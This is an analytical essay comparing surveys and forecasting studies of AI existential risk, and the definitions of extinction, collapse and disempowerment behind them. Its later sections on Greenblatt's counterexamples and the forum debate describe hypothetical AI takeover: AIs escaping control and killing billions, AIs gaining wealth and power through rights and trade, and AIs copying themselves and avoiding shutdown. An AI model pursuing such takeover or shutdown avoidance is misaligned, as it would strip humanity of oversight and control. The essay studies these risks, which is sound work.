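Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed in January 2024 as variations on one theme, a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers*, for instance, called the figure the chance that superhuman AI "will cause human extinction". Such reports leave out disempowerment, which the question combined with extinction, and present the median answer as a consensus. Half of the respondents gave 5% or more, and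 many gave far more.

Grace and colleagues headed their discussion of these results "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", which makes it easier to mistake them for estimates of extinction alone. In the FAQ, Grace warns that this shorthand can mislead, especially if "extinction" makes people think of different causes than "permanent and severe human disempowerment" would. This is a real danger for the gradual route, because someone who reads "extinction" is more likely to picture an engineered virus than an economy that no longer needs workers.

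Scientific American mostly reported a different complaint, that the survey was biased towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at everything will be built. The question about five kinds of outcome does tell respondents to assume this, but the three wordings about extinction or disempowerment do not.

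Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that busy senior researchers were less likely to reply.

Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers regard existential risk as a concern. In the FAQ, she adds that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so worried people had little reason to reply more often than others. She also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

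Mitchell was partly right about seniority. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invited researcher. But 59% of those who took part gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, compared with 58% of all respondents. These checks make it unlikely that a few highly worried people produced the 5% median.

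They don't address a complaint from Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took the survey and later regretted it. He said it encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. A question that named mechanisms would have let respondents divide their probability between sudden and gradual catastrophes.

### The same question at a Harvard book talk

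The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) adapted the AI Impacts question for people attending a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the speaker, is president of MIRI and co-wrote the book under discussion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered both before and after the event.

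Before Soares spoke, their median answer was in the 40–60% range and their mean was about 50%. That median is around ten times the AI researchers' 5%, though the mean is only about three times the researchers' mean. AI safety leaders at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security answered a similar question and gave a median of 25%.

Part of the gap is probably because people who choose to attend an evening event about a book with that title are more worried than most. Kestin and Soares also told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out many futures in which governments prevent a disaster. Respondents picked from seven ranges instead of writing a number, and had seen more than two further years of AI progress.

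After about an hour of talk, discussion and audience questions, the median had risen to the 60–80% range and the mean to 57%. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. Some people may have felt social pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous.

The new estimates are as hard to split between extinction and permanent disempowerment as the old ones. Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction, so people were presumably thinking about extinction, but anyone who became more worried about permanent disempowerment would also have raised their estimate.

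### What experts worry about

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reject asking researchers for such probabilities. They argue that this treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. In the summer of 2024, the team at University College London (UCL) instead asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team analysed 4,260 completed surveys and sorted the 3,718 written answers to this question into categories by hand.

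Only 3% of researchers named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Several slower social harms also came up more often than existential risk:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Keeping AI under human control and in line with human values | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
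| Existential risk | 3% |

One respondent feared that AI might replace white-collar jobs entirely, causing mass unemployment from which "there may be no way out". Another worried that AI "centralizes power in the hands of a few corporate actors". Both worries resemble early steps in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But the UCL team didn't ask whether people expected these harms to become permanent, and a long period of unemployment is very different from humanity losing control of its future.

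The UCL team's summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes "Our survey suggests not". This is too strong, because a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance could still name misinformation as their main worry if it is already happening and they feel able to do something about it. The 3% who put existential risk first and the half who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 5% chance were answering different questions, and both figures could be accurate for the same population.

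Grace also doubts that the UCL respondents are as representative as her own. In the FAQ she gives response rates of 4% for the UCL survey and 15% for the AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but they count everyone who started the survey. The answers they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited.

The AI Impacts survey comes closest to comparing gradual and sudden catastrophe in its question about concerns. In the journal version of the paper, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues list eleven scenarios that respondents rated by how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. Worsening inequality and authoritarian control of populations both ranked high, and more than 70% of respondents said each deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh, and automation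 that leaves most people economically powerless came ninth. The tenth scenario, in which AI systems with the wrong goals "reduce the role of humans in making decisions", would fit best with such systems gradually taking over decisions from humans.

Grace and colleagues point out that respondents might rate a scenario as concerning because they find it likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and we can't tell which from their answers. We therefore can't conclude that respondents thought a sudden catastrophe more likely than economic powerlessness.

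Newer surveys also show a lot of concern about slow harms. The think tank CFR surveyed 350 experts, whose top concerns included labour market disruption, democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to regulate them. In the 2026 Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, power centralisation ranked near the top for both severity and concern.

Experts' concern about a risk can also differ greatly from their more careful assessment of it. In the Delphi study, experts ranked overreliance on AI and its unsafe use eighth among 24 risks when they chose their top concerns, but it came 20th in their severity ratings. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have reacted to whatever was most prominent in risks outside their field, or cared about things that the severity scale missed. Overreliance is one way people could gradually hand over their influence, and a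 five-year scale based on deaths, financial losses and damage to institutions might well miss most of that.

Even the high severity rank of power centralisation is somewhat uncertain. It scored 3.47 out of 5, and the three risks above it all scored 3.49. The 18% estimate for catastrophic harm had a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 25%. Saeri and colleagues also note that some experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss.

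## Forecasting panels that count deaths

Answers to the AI Impacts question depend partly on what each respondent regards as severe disempowerment. Forecasting researchers usually avoid this problem by asking how many people will die. The newest such forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute's regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

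Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people today, within five years. They answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

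| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Each column assumes a particular pace of progress, so neither is an overall forecast. Someone who accepted both figures for 2100, and thought rapid progress had a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, would put the overall risk at 3.6%. If those chances were reversed, the overall risk would be 8.4%. Any overall figure from this panel would therefore depend heavily on how soon its members expect very capable AI.

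The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the panel's previous wave, the median expert expected AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, if it happens this century. This fairly late date suggests a typical panellist's overall estimate is closer to the slow column. But the panel may be underestimating the pace. Its median forecasts for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours, and Anthropic's Mythos model passed three hours in May, before the wave closed.

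The forecasts also depend on the number of deaths specified in the question. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues used a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, among other criteria, and their experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of reaching it by 2030. The LEAP experts' estimates for the same year were 1% or less. The two panels may not disagree much, since a cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anybody.

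### Why researchers count deaths

A shared definition lets forecasters find out whether they disagree. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the case for strict definitions in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When his team looked for earlier estimates of AI risk, they found definitions ranging from people being annoyed by AI to AI causing human extinction. They spent about six months writing their own definitions for a large forecasting tournament, including roughly three pages defining an AI-caused existential catastrophe.

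Deaths suit forecasting questions because people can count how many have occurred by a fixed date. A question about permanent disempowerment would be harder to settle, because people could argue indefinitely over how much influence humans still had and whether they might regain what they had lost.

The main advantage of counting deaths is that everyone forecasts the same thing. Having a checkable outcome matters less for rewarding accurate forecasters, because nobody can wait until 2100 to hand out prizes. For its long-range questions, Karger's team used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say and would work equally well for a question with no checkable answer.

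If a government started a nuclear war on the advice of an AI system, investigators might agree on the number of dead but dispute whether AI had directly caused the war. The institute asked Wave 9 panellists about a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, and calculated AI's share of the risk for each person. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk to AI under rapid progress, and about 30% under slow progress. Panellists who attributed more of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it's hard to imagine one without it. Others thought the dangers that don't involve AI were also substantial.

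A death threshold misses some catastrophes, both gradual and sudden. The LEAP question would not count a future in which people gradually lost all influence but stayed alive and comfortable, or one in which automated forces seized power in one of Christiano's bloodless revolutions. The five-year window also excludes some deaths, because a decline spread over many decades might never kill a tenth of humanity within five years.

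But the LEAP question also includes disasters from which humanity could recover. The 10% figure for rapid progress is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the risk of existential catastrophe from AI. The published results include no separate forecast for extinction, so we can't tell how much of that 10% is the risk of extinction.

### The panel's closest question to slow decline

Wave 9 did include one question about slower political damage. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Panellists forecast how many of the ten would be authoritarian by 2040. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number to stay about the same.

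Under rapid progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the other eight countries would become authoritarian, bringing the number of authoritarian countries to at least four, and a 5% chance that the number would reach five or more. The eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. Panellists who expected more backsliding argued that AI would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

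The 25% is not a direct estimate of gradual disempowerment, because democratic backsliding could have other causes. It could be an early symptom of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which governments stop needing their citizens, but it could also result from an authoritarian leader using better surveillance, which would leave some humans in charge.

An authoritarian country can also become democratic again, and the forecast stops at 2040. To derive a probability of gradual disempowerment from this figure, a forecaster would need to estimate how likely the decline was to spread across the world, become permanent, and leave AI systems rather than a human elite in control. The panel wasn't asked about any of this. The 25% could also be too low as a guide to disempowerment, because countries could keep holding fair elections while their governments and companies handed more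 and more decisions to AI, and the index might not register the change.

### The 2022 tournament

The best source for forecasts that separate extinction from mass death is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an older project by the same institute. It ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at what other teams had written. They could revise their forecasts throughout.

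Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the results for AI. As in LEAP, a catastrophe meant more than 10% of humans dying within five years. "Extinction" meant a population below 5,000, which is slightly broader than everyone dying. The ratios in this table are calculated from the published medians.

| Median forecast for AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts: catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
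| AI experts: extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| *Extinction as a share of catastrophe* | *6%* | *22%* | *25%* |
| Superforecasters: catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters: extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| *Extinction as a share of catastrophe* | *1%* | *4%* | *18%* |

The experts' estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters', and their estimate of the risk of extinction was about eight times as high. But extinction made up a fairly similar share of each group's catastrophe risk, about 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Both groups seem to have thought that most AI catastrophes large enough to kill a tenth of humanity would leave survivors.

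The superforecasters still thought an AI catastrophe was unusually likely to end in extinction. For nuclear war, they gave 4% to catastrophe and 0.074% to extinction, a ratio of only about 2%. The AI ratio is also higher for later dates in both groups. One plausible reason is that killing nearly everybody takes a far more capable system than killing a tenth of humanity, and forecasters expected such systems to arrive later.

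The teams' written arguments help explain why the ratio isn't higher. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that hunting them down would take an AI great effort for little gain. More worried participants replied that an AI could kill people without targeting them, for instance by using up resources they need or by cooling the planet to suit its own hardware.

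These ratios compare extinction with mass death, so neither number includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Switching from a total based on the loss of humanity's potential to one that counts only extinction would remove those futures too, so the ratios cover only part of the share removed.

Hadshar's comparison with Toby Ord's forecast shows how hard it is to estimate the probability of disempowerment from other forecasts. Ord gave AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, under his broad definition, by 2120, while the tournament's AI experts gave it a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The seven-point difference isn't an estimate of disempowerment, because Ord's deadline was twenty years later and he may simply be more worried than those experts in general.

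Even careful writers can lose track of these differences. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) quote Ord's broad definition in a footnote, but later present his one-in-six estimate for all existential catastrophes as the probability of extinction. They also define p(doom) to include permanent disempowerment, but illustrate it with the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, which excludes disempowerment.

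The ratios also warrant caution because each divides one median by another, so they may differ a good deal from the typical person's own ratio. Only about 30 AI experts answered, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* asked who they were. Among experts in all subjects, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup and 51% dropped out, compared with 9% and 19% of the superforecasters. Such selection may partly explain why the 2022 experts' 12% is higher than even the LEAP experts' 10% for rapid progress.

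The smallest probabilities are the hardest to measure. When the institute surveyed the public, people's estimates of the probability of extinction were about a million times lower if they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than if they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible, because the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this. If the format did affect them, it probably distorted the extinction forecasts more than the catastrophe forecasts, changing the ratio between them.

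### What the tournament's record shows so far

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts and the superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

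Both groups had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so this wasn't general skepticism about technology. Over all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts in each field were almost equally accurate. Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change.

The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but so far it hasn't. People's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about existential risk.

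The errors about AI give some reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates, because many of the tournament's arguments were about whether advanced AI would arrive in time to cause a catastrophe. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, assuming human-level AI had arrived by 2070. The same people had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225%. The follow-up question didn't say that AI had to be the cause, so some of the increase may come from other dangers. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%.

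Faster progress is weaker evidence about how likely extinction is relative to catastrophe. That depends on what very capable systems would do and how well people could resist them, and none of the resolved questions tested either.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The people most concerned about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together a smaller group of people who disagreed about AI, and counted both extinction and the collapse of civilisation.

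### Metaculus and the 95% question

Forecasters on the public site Metaculus have directly estimated the probability that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. This avoids dividing one group's median by another. The question isn't quite about extinction, because a 95% fall from today's population would leave about 400 million people alive.

The Metaculus community's answer has changed a lot. An undated snapshot of Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), probably the oldest because it has the fewest forecasters, has a median of 68%. Around the end of 2024, the series had a median of 45%, with a range from 13% to 86%. By August 2025, the figure was 22% on a related question by Tamay, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018).

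The 22% is close to the tournament's ratios of 25% and 18%, but given such large swings, the agreement could easily be a coincidence. A figure from August 2025 is also a poor guide to what the community thinks in late 2026.

The changes matter because forecasters can multiply this answer by two others to estimate the chance that AI kills at least 95% of humanity this century. In August 2025, the community gave a 35% chance that the population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. In October 2024, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) put the chance that AI would be responsible for a global catastrophe, if one occurred, at 30%. Multiplying these by the 22% gives a total of 2.3%. Replacing the 22% with 45% would give 4.7%, and with 68%, 7.1%. Different people answered the questions at different times, so none of these products is really anyone's forecast.

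This series can also miss a slow decline. A population that shrank by 9% every five years would lose about 61% of its people in fifty years without ever meeting the 10% threshold.

Metaculus forecasters give a much lower probability on a separate question about whether humans will go extinct before 2100. A commenter on *Is It So Much to Ask* noted in July 2025 that the community gave extinction a 0.5% chance, while its answers to the broader series implied a 3.5% chance of a 95% fall in population from any cause. Some of that gap could be real, since hundreds of millions of people might survive such a fall. But for the whole gap to be real, humanity would have to last until 2100 in six out of seven such cases.

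Growiec and Prettner cite a more recent Metaculus forecast, from March 2026, of a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. They also relay a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because a forecaster who wrongly predicts survival won't be alive to lose points.

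## A forecasting study that counted only extinction and collapse

Participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely about AI, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up in April and May 2023 to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study. The team recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, helped to find the concerned participants.

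The two groups argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Each participant also had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question used a much narrower definition of existential catastrophe than Ord's. But the same people also forecast some of the outcomes that definition left out, so their answers give some idea of how much the definition matters.

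### What the study counted

Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable if it began before 2100 and then, for at least a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the human population stayed below one million.

One participant worked out that the economic condition meant a fall in output of more than 99%, and probably the death of at least 85% of the population. The study therefore counts collapse, but its threshold is far stricter than the tournament's, which was the death of a tenth of humanity. It wouldn't count a collapse from which civilisation recovered after 10,000 years. Almost everything it does count would therefore also be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, which makes it possible to calculate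 a share removed.

The definition leaves out every bad future with more than a million people and a working economy, such as a permanent world dictatorship or permanent rule by AI over a well-fed population.

The team had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition. It later explained that, after interviewing several experts, it couldn't write satisfactory criteria for judging whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had occurred. Criteria for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential were even harder to write. The team's concerned advisers thought that extinction and unrecoverable collapse would cover enough of what worried them.

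Even counting only extinction and collapse required detailed rules. Rosenberg and colleagues had to define "human", partly by descent from people alive in 2022. They ruled that it would not be a catastrophe if everyone chose to become digital. AI would count as the cause only if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed that the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI developments after 2022.

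Even so, nobody in 2100 could confirm that a collapse would last a million years, so the narrow version isn't fully checkable either.

### The forecasts, and what 22 people can show

| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, at the start | 0.1% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
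| Concerned, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics were responsible for little of the change.

Another of the six lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% because of the study's definition. This person had come to give about 10% to an AI takeover that didn't kill everyone, or at least not immediately. The AI might need time to use up the Earth's resources, or it might keep people alive to trade with distant aliens. The person's worry about takeover hadn't obviously shrunk, but the question didn't count these futures, so it left out 10 of the 65 points, or about 15% of their takeover risk.

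The medians don't estimate what any wider group believes. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed, so a large gap between the groups was expected. For comparison, the AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given extinction from AI a median of only 3%. Each group also had just 11 people, so one or two different recruits could have moved its median noticeably. Views varied within the groups too. By the end, the most worried sceptic (2%) was closer to the least worried member of the concerned group (2.4%) than to most other sceptics.

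The study is better evidence about why such people disagree. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well. The groups also didn't expect events before 2030 to resolve much of the disagreement. The most promising question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

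Comparing the same people's answers to different questions is also more informative than comparing separate surveys, though the answers can be unstable. For one question, participants forecast the risk assuming that AI had caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median was 37% when participants were asked to spend about ten minutes on the question, and 17% when they were asked to spend about an hour.

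### An awkward check

The two sides might have disagreed only about whether an AI catastrophe would leave a few survivors. To check, the team asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 1% among sceptics and 32% among concerned participants.

The sceptics' forecast for a disaster on this scale is about eight times their forecast for existential catastrophe. They thought most such disasters would leave enough people to recover. The concerned group's 32% is only 1.3 times its starting median of 25% for existential catastrophe, or 1.6 times its final median of 20%. Its members apparently thought that an AI that killed most people would usually kill everyone or leave too few survivors to rebuild.

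The two groups explained this difference on the forum. A concerned participant argued that an AI capable of killing 60% of people would be clever enough to wait until it could kill everyone. A sceptic replied that a more powerful AI would have less need to exterminate anybody, so the AIs most likely to succeed would be the least likely to try. Others pointed out that mass death doesn't require a hostile AI. For example, a genetic modification to rice could go wrong, and the resulting chaos could kill many people.

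Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the disagreement was about more than whether a very small number of people would survive. That seems right, because 1% and 32% are still far apart. But the check is weak evidence for the main definition, because it counts more kinds of mass death but still leaves out futures in which AI takes control and most people live. It also adds disasters from which humanity could recover, so the extra 7 to 12 points in the concerned group's forecast aren't necessarily existential risk.

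### Greenblatt's missing three quarters

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised the problem of survivors soon after the study came out. He thought its definition excluded roughly 75% of the existential risk from AI takeover. He didn't see why a typical takeover would make the economy collapse or the population fall below a million. He expected the economy to grow enormously, and whoever was in power to keep some humans around.

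In one of his counterexamples, AI systems escape human control and take over the world by force, killing hundreds of millions or billions of people. A reasonable number survive. The AIs keep nearly all resources but leave humans a tiny fraction, perhaps a billionth or a trillionth, out of slight kindness or for some strategic reason. If AIs have spread through space, that fraction could still support a vast human population. The study wouldn't count this future, despite the killings, because output stays high and there are always more than a million people.

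In another counterexample, there is no massacre. AI systems gain some power and negotiate for legal rights. They then compete peacefully in the economy and respect people's ordinary property, but not the idea that space belongs to humanity. Through their work they eventually acquire most of the world's wealth and power. This is close to the route that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and a count of extinction and collapse can miss it completely. Greenblatt accepted that people might disagree about how bad this future is, because everyone alive at the time could still have a full life. He called it an existential catastrophe because of what humanity would lose in the long run.

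The team agreed with Greenblatt that it needed better questions about takeover. It also defended the definition as a reasonable fit for the people in the study, saying it seemed to capture much of the risk the concerned group had in mind. Greenblatt had noticed that the group's 32% forecast for mass death didn't match his expectations.

The reply is fair but limited. If the definition captured only a quarter of the median concerned participant's takeover risk, that person's total would be about 80%, which is very high even for this group. The participant who moved 10 points to takeover without extinction had 85% of the risk inside the definition, roughly the opposite of Greenblatt's split.

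However, the team looked for participants likely to give more than a 10% chance to extinction or collapse, which may have made the definition fit their views better. Someone who was just as worried about takeover but expected most people to survive would have been less likely to qualify. The advisers who approved the definition were also concerned about AI and may have had the same expectations as the participants.

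A small change to the rules might have narrowed the dispute. The study's separate question about economic growth excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, but its published criteria for a collapse did not. If they had, a future in which AIs ran a booming economy and humans controlled almost none of it might have counted as a collapse.

### Why takeover is hard to ask about

Greenblatt suggested judging whether AI had taken control by asking whether the AIs in charge could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. The team liked this test because it thought control over resources and power was the main thing to define. But the test would also count cases where people deliberately handed power to AI successors whose values they shared, which Greenblatt wanted to exclude. So he added that the AIs must either not have been intended as successors, or have turned out so badly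 aligned that the people who appointed them would regret it.

Each addition brings the question closer to what people fear but makes it harder to judge. An outside panel could perhaps establish that AIs controlled the armed forces and the power grid. It would have much more trouble determining whether the people who gave the AIs control would regret it, particularly if those people were dead or the AIs had influenced their opinions.

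The study had tried a simpler version, asking when AI would have "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". For this to count, the gap in power between AI and people also had to be at least as wide as the gap between people and other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

This comes closer to permanent disempowerment than anything else in the study, but the change didn't have to be permanent, unwanted or harmful to count. Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily mind it. The team acknowledged that the wording allowed for a good outcome in which people chose to defer to AI advisers, and that it was unclear how to answer if humans and AI merged. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute listed a better definition of takeover among its aims for future research.

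Suppose one person held both of the concerned group's medians. A date of 2045 presumably means at least a 50% chance that AI will be the main force in the world by then, and the same person gives a 20% chance of extinction or collapse by 2100. Even if AI had displaced humans in every one of those catastrophes, that leaves at least 30 percentage points for futures in which AI is in charge and humanity has neither died out nor collapsed.

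How much those 30 points add to the total depends on how the person judges the futures they represent. If all of them are existential catastrophes, the total is at least 50%, and the study's definition excludes at least 60% of it. If people in those futures have willingly handed control to AI that serves them well, perhaps none of the 30 points count, and the definition excludes very little. The study provides no way to distinguish these cases. Real participants also may not have held both median forecasts.

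### Futures that are bad but not final

At a participant's suggestion, the team also ran a survey on a wider range of outcomes. The survey defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. It measured well-being by how people in the median country rate their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. In 2020–2022 that country was Bolivia, with a rating of about 5.7.

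| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Humans deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls below half its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because humans misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
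| Well-being below 4, mainly because of AI without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |
| Well-being between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but isn't widely deployed | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |
| Other | 4% | 1% |

The first six rows are the severe outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 35% chance that at least one of them would happen before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 7.6%. Under the study's narrower main definition, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Using the wider set therefore less than doubles the concerned group's median but makes the sceptics' more than sixty times as high.

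Counting only extinction and unrecoverable collapse leaves out about 43% of the concerned group's severe risk and 98% of the sceptics'. These percentages are approximate because they are ratios of medians. They also aren't shares of existential risk, because a halved population could recover and a miserable period could end. Still, they suggest that forecasters who give extinction a very low probability may give other disasters a much higher one.

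The two groups' forecasts were closer still for the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one of the severe outcomes would occur in that time, and the sceptics gave 30%.

| When a severe outcome occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

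The 30% comes from subtracting the sceptics' 70% in the last row from 100%. The exact size of the remaining gap means little, because adding up their medians for the three periods gives almost 40% instead, and nobody has a record of forecasting over centuries. The study broke the risk down by type of outcome only up to 2100. Most of the concerned group's risk before then is extinction, but nobody knows how much of the sceptics' later risk is extinction, so the two groups may be predicting quite different disasters.

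The sixth row comes closest to a harmful version of gradual disempowerment. It covers AI making life worse through accidents, misalignment or "other decentralized effects on society", without anyone directing it. The sceptics gave this a probability of 2.5%, higher than the concerned group's 1%.

The difference remains among futures in which powerful AI is deployed and at least half of the population survives, so sceptics' lower forecasts for extinction don't explain it. The four rows that describe those futures add up to 51% for the concerned group and 45.5% for the sceptics. Undirected harm of this kind makes up about 2% of the concerned group's total and 5.5% of the sceptics'. These figures are rough, particularly because the team had to discard one sceptic's answers to those four questions, but they suggest that sceptics don't dismiss every sort of AI catastrophe.

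The survey classified futures by how people would rate their lives, not by who would be in charge, so a gradual and permanent loss of control that left people contented would count as a future with high well-being and wouldn't appear in that row. Some of the 38% that the concerned group gave to the happiest outcome could therefore cover futures that Kulveit and colleagues would call a catastrophe.

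### What a slow timetable implies

The sceptics gave a 90% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%. But their median date for AI displacing humans was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen, which Rosenberg and colleagues took to mean that they thought it less than 50% likely.

The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. AI that could do 95% of mental work might still need people for a long tail of important tasks, as had happened with self-driving cars. Robots would lag behind software, and AI would need good robots to gain power in the physical world. Companies and governments would take time to adopt new systems, and might decide against some of them because of cost or danger. Some sceptics expected humans and AI to change together and slowly merge.

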